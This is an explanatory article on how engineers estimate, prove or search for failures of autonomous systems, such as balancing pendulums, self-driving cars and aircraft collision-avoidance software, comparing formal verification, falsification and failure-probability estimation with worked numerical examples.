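# Estimating how often autonomous and robotic systems fail

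## What failure means for an autonomous system, and three questions to ask about it

Failure probability estimation means estimating how often an autonomous system will break a safety requirement under the conditions it is likely to meet. Autonomous systems are machines that choose their own actions based on sensor data, such as driverless trucks, household robots and the computers that steer aircraft away from one another. Estimation is one branch of safety validation, which assesses whether a system is safe enough to enter service. The other main branches are verification, which means attempting to prove that the system never breaks the requirement, and falsification, which means searching for at least one case where it does. Most of this work is done in simulation because real crashes are rare and testers want to avoid causing them.

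Such systems are closed-loop, meaning their actions change their surroundings, which then determine what they observe and do next. Many also have learned components, which are parts (usually neural networks) whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

### A pendulum under random pushes

An inverted pendulum is a rod balanced above its pivot, with a motor that applies torque to keep it upright. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) simulates one pushed by random torques for 20 time steps. This small system has every part that the larger systems have. It fails if its angle from the vertical exceeds π/4 radians (45 degrees) in either direction.

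At each step the system observes its state, and a policy turns the observation into an action, in this case a motor torque. A policy is any rule that maps observations to actions, whether an engineer programmed it or a network learned it. The random push is a disturbance, which is a random input from the environment, the sensors or the actuators that a tester can control in simulation. Sensor noise and a pedestrian's sudden acceleration are also disturbances. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, observations, actions and disturbances in one run. The pendulum receives one push per step, so 20 numbers describe all the pushes in a run. Delecki and colleagues also tested a model of the F-16 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system, in which each run has six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 numbers.

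The environment distribution, written $P_0$, assigns probabilities to the conditions a system will meet. For the pendulum, it describes how often pushes of each strength occur. For a car, it would cover weather, sensor noise and the behaviour of other drivers. Engineers build it from data or expert judgement. A change in $P_0$ changes the failure rate even if the machine stays the same.

What counts as a failure also needs a definition. A safety measure $f$ gives each run a score, with low values unsafe, and the run is a failure when $f$ is at most a threshold $\gamma$. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, set out this notation for driverless cars, with the shortest time to collision during a run as their main example of $f$. For the pendulum a natural choice is the margin that remains at the worst moment,

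$$f = \frac{\pi}{4} - \max_t |\theta_t|, \qquad \gamma = 0,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle at step $t$. Requirements with several conditions reduce to a single number in the same way. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A quantity called robustness then measures how far a run stayed from breaking that rule, or by how much it broke it.

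The failure probability $p$ is the probability, under $P_0$, that a run fails. For the pendulum, Delecki and colleagues simulated ten million runs, counted the falls, and estimated $p$ at 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, or about one run in 51,000. A failure mode is a group of failures that come about in the same way. The pendulum has two, toppling to the left and toppling to the right. The failure distribution is the environment distribution restricted to the runs that fail, and it shows which failures are more likely.

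The same vocabulary applies to a commercial product. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the driving software of an autonomous truck in a simulated highway scene where another vehicle merges into its lane. The disturbance is an error, at every time step, in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. One of the two search methods uses the smallest distance between the vehicles as its safety measure, and a collision counts as a failure whoever is at fault. In one batch of 300 runs the truck collided nine times, and in four of those it would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute only the other five to the planning software.

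### Why errors have to be judged in the loop

Engineers often grade a learned component outside the loop, by comparing its output with the right answers on recorded data, one frame at a time. The pendulum shows how misleading that grade can be. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, gave a pendulum a camera and a small neural network that estimates the angle $\theta$ and the angular velocity $\omega$ from two consecutive images. A programmed controller then picks the torque $a$ from those estimates. The motion follows

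$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \omega_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \left(\frac{3g}{2\ell}\sin\theta_t + \frac{3a_t}{m\ell^2}\right)\Delta t,$$

with $g = 10$ m/s², a rod of length $\ell = 1$ m and mass $m = 1$ kg, a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.05 s, and a motor that can deliver at most 2 N·m. (The paper prints the gravity term without $\Delta t$, evidently a slip.) The controller's rule simplifies to

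$$a = -\hat\omega - \operatorname{sign}(\hat\theta)\sqrt{60\,(1-\cos\hat\theta)},$$

where the hats mark estimates.

Suppose the pendulum is at rest at 0.2 rad. Gravity accelerates it away from the vertical at about 2.98 rad/s². With a correct estimate, the controller applies a torque of −1.09 N·m, which accelerates the pendulum back at 3.28 rad/s², slightly more than enough to overcome gravity. If the estimate is 0.2 rad too high, the controller applies the full 2 N·m and the pendulum returns faster. If the estimate is 0.2 rad too low, it places the pendulum upright, so the controller applies no torque and the pendulum falls. A mean-squared-error score penalises both errors equally because they are the same size.

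Duration matters as much as direction. If the estimate is 0.2 rad too low for a single frame and correct afterwards, the pendulum drifts out to about 0.22 rad and turns back. If the same error recurs in every frame, with the velocity still correct, the angle passes 0.41 rad at the tenth step. Beyond that angle, gravity is stronger than the motor at full power. The controller calls for full power one step later, too late to recover, and the pendulum passes π/4 at the eighteenth step. An isolated error twice as large has less effect. If the estimate is 0.4 rad for one frame while the pendulum is upright and at rest, the controller pushes hard when no push is needed, and the pendulum swings to about 0.08 rad before it settles.

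Corso and colleagues trained networks to take account of this. A network trained to minimise the ordinary squared error on 10,000 examples kept the pendulum up for an average of 234 steps out of a possible 500, with a standard error of 62 over five trials. A second network, trained on the same data but with an added penalty for each error based on its estimated effect on the rest of the run, averaged 492 steps, with a standard error of 6. The same approach cut the collision risk by up to 37% in simulated encounters between aircraft, where the network had to spot the other plane.

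On the road, which object a perception system misses can matter more than how many it misses. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that typical error metrics count missing a pedestrian who steps into the road nearby the same as missing a distant object. Many driving policies learn by copying recorded human driving, and *LaWanle* (2026) notes that their errors compound once they leave the states the human driver visited. Testing on recorded data cannot reveal this compounding, because each frame puts the car back where the human was. A closed-loop test instead scores a policy under "its own induced state distribution", as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it.

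How closely open-loop and closed-loop tests agree depends on which open-loop score is used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners tested both ways. Across seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the human's path had no significant correlation with a closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). The planner with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score. This is poor evidence that no relation exists, because there were only seven planners and the weak correlation ran in the expected direction. A newer open-loop score, which counts collisions and progress along the route, predicted the driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

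Even so, the planner with the best open-loop collision score came only fifth of the eight in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. A driving score that penalizes slow driving measures something other than safety, so a tester who wants a probability of collision needs a different $f$.

Faults in complex systems often arise where one component passes its output to another, so O'Kelly and colleagues test the whole vehicle, from camera images to steering commands.

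### Can it fail, how can it fail, how often does it fail

Once the closed-loop system and its failures are defined, there are three questions to ask: whether the system can fail at all (verification), how it can fail (falsification), and how often it fails (estimation). A fourth task, finding the most likely failure, falls between falsification and estimation. The survey by Corso and colleagues defines this task along with falsification and estimation, but does not cover formal verification. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification, estimation and formal methods within one framework.

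| Task | What it takes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a set of starting states and disturbances, a specification | A proof that no run in the set fails, a counterexample, or no verdict |
| Falsification | A simulator, a range of disturbances to search, a specification and usually a safety measure to guide the search | At least one failing run, or nothing |
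| Most-likely failure | The same, plus the environment distribution | The likeliest failing run that the search found |
| Estimation | A simulator, a safety measure and threshold, the environment distribution | An estimate of the failure probability |

A pendulum can also illustrate verification. *Inverted Pendulum* is a worked example for JuliaReach, software that computes every state a system can reach. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons. This pendulum has different constants and a different requirement. Its angle must lie between 0 and 1 rad from time 0.5 to time 1. For all starting angles from 1 to 1.175 rad and all starting velocities from 0 to 0.2, the software encloses every possible trajectory and proves that the requirement holds, in about eight seconds. For a start at 1.2 rad with velocity 0.2, it proves that the pendulum violates the requirement.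 Neither calculation covers starting angles between 1.175 and 1.2 rad. The example involves no randomness or probabilities.

Falsification on Delecki and colleagues' pendulum would mean searching for any sequence of 20 pushes that topples it. The probability of the pushes doesn't matter, so a sequence of violent shoves that would hardly ever occur is a valid answer. If the search finds no sequence that topples the pendulum, one may still exist.

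The search for the most likely failure also takes probabilities into account. It looks for the sequence of pushes with the highest probability density under $P_0$ among those that topple the pendulum. The survey gives a simple objective to minimise. For a safe run, the objective decreases as the run comes closer to failure, and for a failing run it is the negative of the run's density. The search therefore aims first for a failure and then for more likely ones. The result is still a single trajectory, and its density is not the probability that the pendulum falls, which depends on all the failing trajectories. If pushes to the left and to the right are equally likely and the controller treats both sides alike, the most likely fall to the left has an equally likely mirror image on the right, and the search may return either.

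Estimation returns the failure probability $p$ rather than an example of a failure. It requires the full environment distribution $P_0$, because $p$ is the total probability that $P_0$ assigns to runs with $f \le \gamma$. Many estimation methods also produce a collection of failing runs, which approximates the failure distribution.

### White-box and black-box access

These tasks differ in how much a tester must know about the system's internals. A white-box method works from an explicit description of the system, such as equations of motion or the weights of a network. A black-box method only supplies inputs and records the outputs. In the survey's definition, a system is a black box if its model is unknown *or* too complex to reason about explicitly, so even fully public software can count as one. Size often determines whether a system is a black box. JuliaReach's controller has 50 hidden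 neurons, whereas the network that Corso and colleagues trained to detect aircraft has 7.2 million adjustable parameters. According to the survey, written in 2020, networks with millions of parameters are generally too large to analyze through their weights.

Verification normally needs white-box access, because a proof requires a model of the system. The other tasks need very little access. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from the company Comma AI, with a method that passes in the parameters of a simulated scene and gets back one number, the value of $f$. A manufacturer could take part in such a test without disclosing how its software makes decisions. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab describes an even more restricted case, in which researchers found failures of an aircraft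 collision-avoidance system. They could not see the simulator's state and could influence events only through the seed of its random number generator.

Access to the system is also separate from access to its environment. Delecki and colleagues treat the pendulum's controller as a black box, but their method uses the pendulum's state at every step to choose the next push. To estimate how often the pendulum falls, even a tester who knows nothing about the controller needs $P_0$, which here gives the probabilities of the pushes.

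## The case for proving that a system cannot fail

A safety proof covers every condition in a stated set, including conditions that no tester would think to try. JuliaReach's proof for the pendulum holds for every starting angle and velocity in its range, even if an opponent picks the worst of them. A proof also doesn't depend on how likely each condition is, so it still holds if the traffic or weather changes, as long as the new conditions stay inside the set. O'Kelly and colleagues, who favour estimation, grant that a verified subsystem is still evidence of safety when the estimated distribution shifts. Counting failures gives weaker assurance. A pendulum that falls on average once in 51,000 runs has about a 37% chance of completing a test of 51,000 runs without a fall.

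### How reachability analysis bounds every run

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a system can be in at each moment, then checks whether that set touches anything unsafe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, set it out for systems with a neural-network controller. The state $x_t$ moves in steps of length $\delta$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon_t\big)\,\delta,$$

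where $F$ is the motion without control, $u$ is the network's output, $B$ describes how that output acts on the state, and $\epsilon_t$ is any disturbance from an allowed set.

One test case is a pendulum that starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 rad with a velocity between 0 and 0.2 rad/s. Those ranges form a box. In the first step of 0.05 s, the angle can grow by at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 rad, so it ends between 1 and 1.185 rad. Gravity adds between 0.084 and 0.092 rad/s to the velocity, and the motor adds 0.4 times its torque.

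The software then bounds the torque over the whole box. A common type of neuron passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. The software encloses that bent function between two straight lines, which lets it carry bounds through the network layer by layer. Suppose the torque comes out between −0.6 and −0.5. The new velocity then lies between 0 + 0.084 − 0.24 = −0.156 and 0.2 + 0.092 − 0.2 = 0.092. These ranges form the next box, and the software repeats the calculation.

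Each box is somewhat too large. For example, the lowest velocity above combines the weakest gravity with the strongest torque, and perhaps no single starting state produces both. The excess builds up from step to step. The system is safe if every box stays clear of the unsafe states, but the result is inconclusive if a box touches them, because the overlap may contain only states the system can never reach.

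With more computing time, the software can tighten the bounds. It can cut a box into pieces, or treat a neuron's positive and negative inputs as separate cases, and bound each part on its own. It can also keep the bounds as formulas in terms of the starting state, which preserves the link between angle and velocity that a box discards.

### What a barrier certificate adds

Reachability analysis of this kind covers a fixed number of steps, but a barrier certificate can cover unlimited time. The certificate is a function of the system's state that is negative at every starting state, zero or positive at every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. Its value therefore stays negative throughout every run, which proves that no run can reach an unsafe state without computing where each run goes.

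Take a car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle, braking at a constant rate $b$. A suitable function is

$$h(d, v) = \frac{v^2}{2b} - d,$$

the stopping distance minus the distance left. While the car brakes, both terms shrink at the rate $v$, so $h$ stays constant. A collision means $d = 0$, which would make $h$ zero or positive. A car that starts with $h$ below zero therefore stops in time. The difficulty lies in finding such a function for a complicated system. With a neural network in control, checking that the function never increases also means bounding the network's output over all the relevant states.

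### What current tools can prove

According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the ARCH-COMP competition's report on neural-network controllers surveys the recent techniques. Akinwande and colleagues compared their own tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 test cases from the competition's 2025 benchmarks. In four cases the requirement was false, so no proof was possible. The results for the other eight were as follows.

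| System | State variables | Neurons in the controller | Steps | Tools that proved it (of 6) | Fastest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 3 layers of 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 50 | 4 | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 30 | 3 | 2.4 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | 2 | 265.1 s |
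| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | 2 | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 | 0 | none |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 50 | 0 | none |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved five. No tool proved a requirement for a system with more than six state variables. The largest controller in a successful proof, the one for the cart, has about 21,000 adjustable parameters, while the aircraft-detection network of Corso and colleagues has 7.2 million. Training also affects the difficulty. The two navigation controllers have the same structure and task, but CORA verified the one trained for robustness 36 times faster.

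ARCH-COMP specifies these systems in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues converted them to discrete steps and adapted some rival tools to match. The rankings may therefore differ in the original setting.

The conversion also changed the result for the pendulum. JuliaReach's proof was in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues used the same starting box and the same requirement but modeled the pendulum in steps of 0.05 s, and in that model the requirement is false. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different models, but an engineer still has to decide which model is close enough to the machine.

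### Models, computing cost and cameras

A proof needs a mathematical description of everything that affects the result. According to O'Kelly and colleagues, car manufacturers increasingly use suppliers' hardware and software without having such a description of them. Driving also mixes continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a lane change or a change in a traffic signal. For most systems of that kind, no algorithm can answer every safety question, however long it runs.

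Cameras make the problem harder because, to bound a network's output over a range of positions, the software would need a formula for the image from each position, in any light and weather. Verification tools can handle images when they examine a network outside the loop. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the example of proving that a network still classifies an image correctly after noise is added. O'Kelly and colleagues object that such proofs assume the right answer stays the same throughout the range of changes. On the road, the changes that matter, such as a pedestrian stepping forward, should change the answer.

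### Correct driving and the question of blame

Even with a perfect model, someone has to write down what an autonomous car must never do. O'Kelly and colleagues imagine a car with an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. The car escapes by running a red light, and nobody is hurt. Under a rule against running red lights, this would be a failure. Anyone adding an exception for emergencies would have to define how much danger to others is acceptable. Each exception leads to further ones, and people disagree about many of them.

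No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes a car on a highway with other vehicles on every side. The car cannot prevent a neighbour from swerving into it, and a car that avoided all such positions would have to stay in the parking lot. The paper therefore proposes proving that a car never *causes* a crash. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into formulas, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken".

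For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than $a$ during that time and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho = 1$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_{\min} = 4$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 21 m while it responds and 60.5 m while it brakes, and the front car covers 25 m, so the safe distance is $21 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5$ m.

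The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction. While the distance is safe, no collision can occur. Once it becomes unsafe, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this, so each dangerous interval ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. A car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to confirm that no collisions occur along the lane.

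The guarantee depends on the assumed braking limits. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops after 20 m, and in the worst case the rear car needs 5 m more than it has. Assuming a higher limit for the front car makes the proof cover more cases, but the rear car must drive more cautiously. With no limit, the rear car must allow for any vehicle ahead stopping instantly, and the safe distance rises to 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values.

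O'Kelly and colleagues reply that no specification can fully define blame, because fault is partly a matter of opinion. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) likewise treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, and notes that the RSS proposal does not express its rules in formal logic. O'Kelly and colleagues prefer to count every crash, whoever is at fault, and use the environment distribution to estimate how likely each kind is. This avoids the dispute over blame, but it requires a good model of how other people drive.

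A proof about blame also does not establish how often a car will crash. A car that always obeys RSS could still crash often on roads where other drivers regularly break RSS's assumptions. The proof covers only planning. For perception errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a statistical argument, and they intend redundant sensors and about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to support a target of one fatality per billion hours. Their overall safety claim therefore still includes a failure probability. RSS is most persuasive as a check on the planner, where the assumptions are few and a regulator can inspect them. O'Kelly and colleagues regard verification and estimation as complementary.

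### The MountainCar test

MountainCar is a standard exercise for learned controllers. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Ivanov and colleagues built a neural-network controller and proved that it scores above 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4 if the car starts at rest.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), used this controller to test a new method for estimating small probabilities. They kept the range of positions but drew the starting velocity from a normal distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0, 10^{-4})$. If the second number is a variance, as is usual, the standard deviation is 0.01, in a simulator that caps the speed at 0.07. To get a reference value, they ran 50 million ordinary simulations. A share of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about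 800 runs, scored 90 or less, which is enough to estimate the rate to within several percent.

The proof was correct, but it covered only states in which the velocity is exactly zero. A velocity drawn from a normal distribution has zero probability of being exactly zero, so the theorem applied to essentially none of the 50 million runs and would have been compatible with any failure rate in this test. What a proof guarantees depends on its stated domain, and a reader could easily take "formally verified" to cover a car that is already rolling slightly.

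The test also does not show that verification cannot handle moving starts. An engineer could ask for a proof over a range of starting velocities. If the range included any of the failing starts, a sound tool would not certify it, and might return one of them as a counterexample. "Failure" here means a score that is too low. Because the score deducts points for engine effort, a car may reach the top of the hill and still fail.

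### Computing a probability from a formal model

Verification can also produce a probability. Probabilistic model checking takes a formal model in which every transition has a probability and calculates, without sampling, the chance of reaching a failure state by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead there.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied it to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an airplane on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's position and heading from a camera image, and a controller steers accordingly. To avoid modelling the camera, the researchers replaced both camera and network with a table of error rates, measured on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answer. These are the rates for heading:

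| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers position. The controller and the plane's motion follow simple rules, so the first steps can be worked out by hand. The plane starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller wrongly steers right with probability 0.266, mostly because the network estimates a left heading. The plane is then right of the line and heading right. If the controller steers right again, the heading passes the 35-degree limit and the run fails. This second error requires wrong estimates of both heading and position, and has probability 0.037. The probability of both errors is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or 0.0098. Steering left twice adds almost nothing, so the chance of a heading failure within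 two steps is about 1%.

PRISM, the study's model checker, does this calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. Its speed does not depend on the network's size, because the model no longer includes the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed, and the calculated failure probabilities fell.

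The answer is exact for the model, but the model relies on measured error rates and strong assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images represent what the camera will meet in service, which is the same problem as getting the environment distribution right. Their model also draws each step's error independently, whereas a patch of glare could cause the same wrong estimate several times in a row. Repeated errors can be far more dangerous than isolated ones, as in the example of the pendulum with a camera. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but that calculation could not get beyond a four-step horizon in two hours.

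Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, deal with uncertain rates by giving the model checker ranges and updating them while the robot works. For an event that happens regularly, the updated rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t},$$

where $n$ is the number of events seen in time $t$, $\lambda_0$ is the experts' initial guess, and $t_0$ is the amount of observation time that the guess is worth. Suppose the experts put the rate between 0.016 and 0.018 per minute and give that guess a weight of 10 to 20 minutes. After one event in the next 10 minutes, the rate lies between 0.044 and 0.059.

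Catastrophic failures need different treatment. The robot has usually never had one, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior, or what experts believed beforehand. Zhao and colleagues ask the experts only for rough statements, such as an 88% chance that the damage rate is below about one in 100 million per unit of time. They then calculate the lowest and highest estimates that any prior consistent with those statements could give.

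They tried the method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the anchor chains of floating wind turbines. The robot had to keep the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and stay within its energy budget. At the third chain, it considered eight plans for the rest of the mission. All eight met the requirements at first, but only seven did after one failed cleaning attempt and five after a second. The robot chose a plan with fewer chains to clean and succeeded on the third attempt. Using ranges makes the result less sensitive to a single wrong guess, but the ranges for damage that has never occurred still depend on the experts' statements.

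## The case for searching for failures and repairing them

Falsification gives engineers a run in which the system fails. They can replay the run, look for the cause, change the design and check whether the change worked. Unlike a proof, falsification does not require a mathematical model of the system. It also does not require reliable probabilities, because a collision in the simulator reveals a failure even if the assumed odds of meeting those conditions are wrong.

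### How a search lowers the safety measure

Purely random testing wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. A falsification method uses the safety measure $f$ to decide what to try next. It simulates a sequence of disturbances, computes $f$, and keeps altering the more dangerous sequences, those with lower $f$, until $f$ falls to the threshold $\gamma$. For the pendulum, $f$ is π/4 (about 0.785) minus the largest angle. If one sequence of pushes tilts the pendulum to 0.5 rad and another tilts it to 0.7 rad, $f$ is 0.285 for the first and 0.085 for the second. Neither sequence topples the pendulum, but the search continues from the second because its $f$ is closer to the threshold.

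Methods differ in how they choose the next sequence. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how $f$ depends on the disturbances and tries the input that looks most promising. A genetic algorithm keeps a small population of inputs, then combines and mutates the most dangerous ones. Planning methods grow a tree of partial runs by adding one short disturbance at a time. Most of these methods need $f$ to guide the search well, but Corso and colleagues warn in their survey that robustness can change abruptly and that variables with large numerical values can dominate it.

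A search can expose a poorly prepared controller quickly. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that steers a simulated car along a winding track with three obstacles. They had trained it until its behaviour stopped improving. On the longest track, placing the obstacles at random took an average of 240 tests to find an arrangement in which the car failed. Bayesian optimisation took 156, and the best version of their own method took 110.

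The method moves some of the obstacles and re-simulates only from the moment when the car would first see a difference. This cut the total simulated driving to about a third of what random placement needed. Guided search doesn't always help. On the shortest track, the genetic algorithm needed 96 tests and random placement needed 84, averaged over 20 attempts. The controller tested fails often enough for random testing to work. Guided search should have a larger advantage when failures are rarer.

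### When an opponent chooses the conditions

A failure probability describes conditions that arise by chance. Suppose a certain series of pushes topples the pendulum and has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring under $P_0$. Someone who can deliver those pushes on purpose can topple the pendulum every time. What matters then is whether

$$\min_{x \in X} f(x) \le \gamma,$$

where $x$ is a sequence of disturbances and $X$ is the set of sequences that the opponent can produce. No probabilities appear in this condition, and minimising $f$ is exactly what falsification does.

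Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, describe a team of seeker robots that searches an area for hider robots. They first kept the search pattern fixed and optimised the hiders' paths to evade it. In a demonstration with three real seekers and five real hiders, the hiders easily escaped detection. Dawson and Fan then optimised the search pattern against such evasions, and the hiders could no longer escape.

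The tester still has to decide what belongs in $X$. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, so a tester who puts no limits on the opponent will find that every car fails. A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence that the system is safe from an opponent than that it is safe from chance, because the opponent may search longer or more effectively, and only a proof covers all of $X$.

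### How adaptive stress testing rewards likely failures

If nobody is trying to cause a crash, the car that swerves at the last moment is a possible failure but an unlikely one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that searches for the most likely failure instead of the most severe. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the actions are disturbances. At each step the learner picks a disturbance $x$ in state $s$ and receives the reward

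$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends safely,} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the miss distance (how far the run stayed from a failure), and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability or density of the disturbance under the environment distribution. Adding the logarithms of $p(x \mid s)$ over a run gives the logarithm of their product, so the total reflects how likely the whole sequence is.

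In the traffic simulation in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), another driver has a 97.6% chance at each step of doing nothing unusual, a 1% chance of speeding up moderately and a 0.1% chance of speeding up sharply. Suppose that either one sharp acceleration or two moderate ones would cause a collision within ten steps. The log probabilities of the ten steps add up to −7.1 with the sharp acceleration and −9.4 with the two moderate ones. The sharp acceleration is about ten times as likely, so the learner selects it.

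The bonus for a collision has to be large enough, or the learner scores higher by leaving the system alone. Ten ordinary steps total −0.2, so if that run ends safely with a miss distance of 3, it scores −3.2. The collision scores only −7.1 without a bonus, but a bonus of 10 raises its score to 2.9.

### Near mid-air collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. The learner could influence events only through the seeds of the random number generator, and it returned to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start. The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seed sequences. It devotes more runs to branches with high rewards but still explores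 those it has rarely tried.

Lee and colleagues ran the search from 100 starting positions for two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs each. It found a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) from 18 of those positions. Plain Monte Carlo simulation found none with the same computing time. The 18% isn't a failure rate, because the search steered the simulations towards near-collisions from starting positions already likely to lead to them. Many of the near-collisions also depended on strange behaviour, such as a pilot manoeuvring against an instruction for several seconds before obeying it.

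With three aircraft, the search succeeded from 25 of 100 starting positions, and some of these runs exposed a weakness in the design. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three can receive conflicting messages. Each then follows the same instruction, so they converge without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. This is a useful check on the method, because the search found a real flaw without prior information about where it was.

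The researchers also searched for cases where ACAS X fails but TCAS does not. They ran a simulator for each system on the same seeds and rewarded the learner for a failure in one and safety in the other. From 2,700 starting positions they found 28 such cases, and 39 when they searched for the reverse. Some of the 28 pointed to a trade-off in ACAS X, which alerts pilots later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

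Such a list of runs is not enough to judge whether the trade-off is worth making. For that, the developers had ordinary Monte Carlo results from about six million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS and 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ with a version of ACAS X, a reduction of 20%.

### Collapse onto one failure mode

Adaptive stress testing searches for the single most likely failure. Once the learner finds one way to cause a failure, it can raise its reward by making that failure more likely, so it may never try another. For example, a learner that has found how to topple the pendulum to the left has little incentive to explore falls to the right.

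Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, measured how much a search can miss. One test used a simulated lunar lander that has errors in its position and orientation readings and fails if it touches down outside the landing pad. They ran two billion ordinary simulations, which would have taken a single processor core 520 days, and estimated the failure probability at 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. They kept 1,000 of the failures as a reference set. After training, 91% of the runs from adaptive stress testing failed, but those runs came close to only 3% of the reference failures.

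Their alternative, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The model starts with random numbers and removes noise in stages until a sequence of disturbances remains. It takes a safety score as input, so a tester can request disturbances that should bring the system to a given distance from failure.

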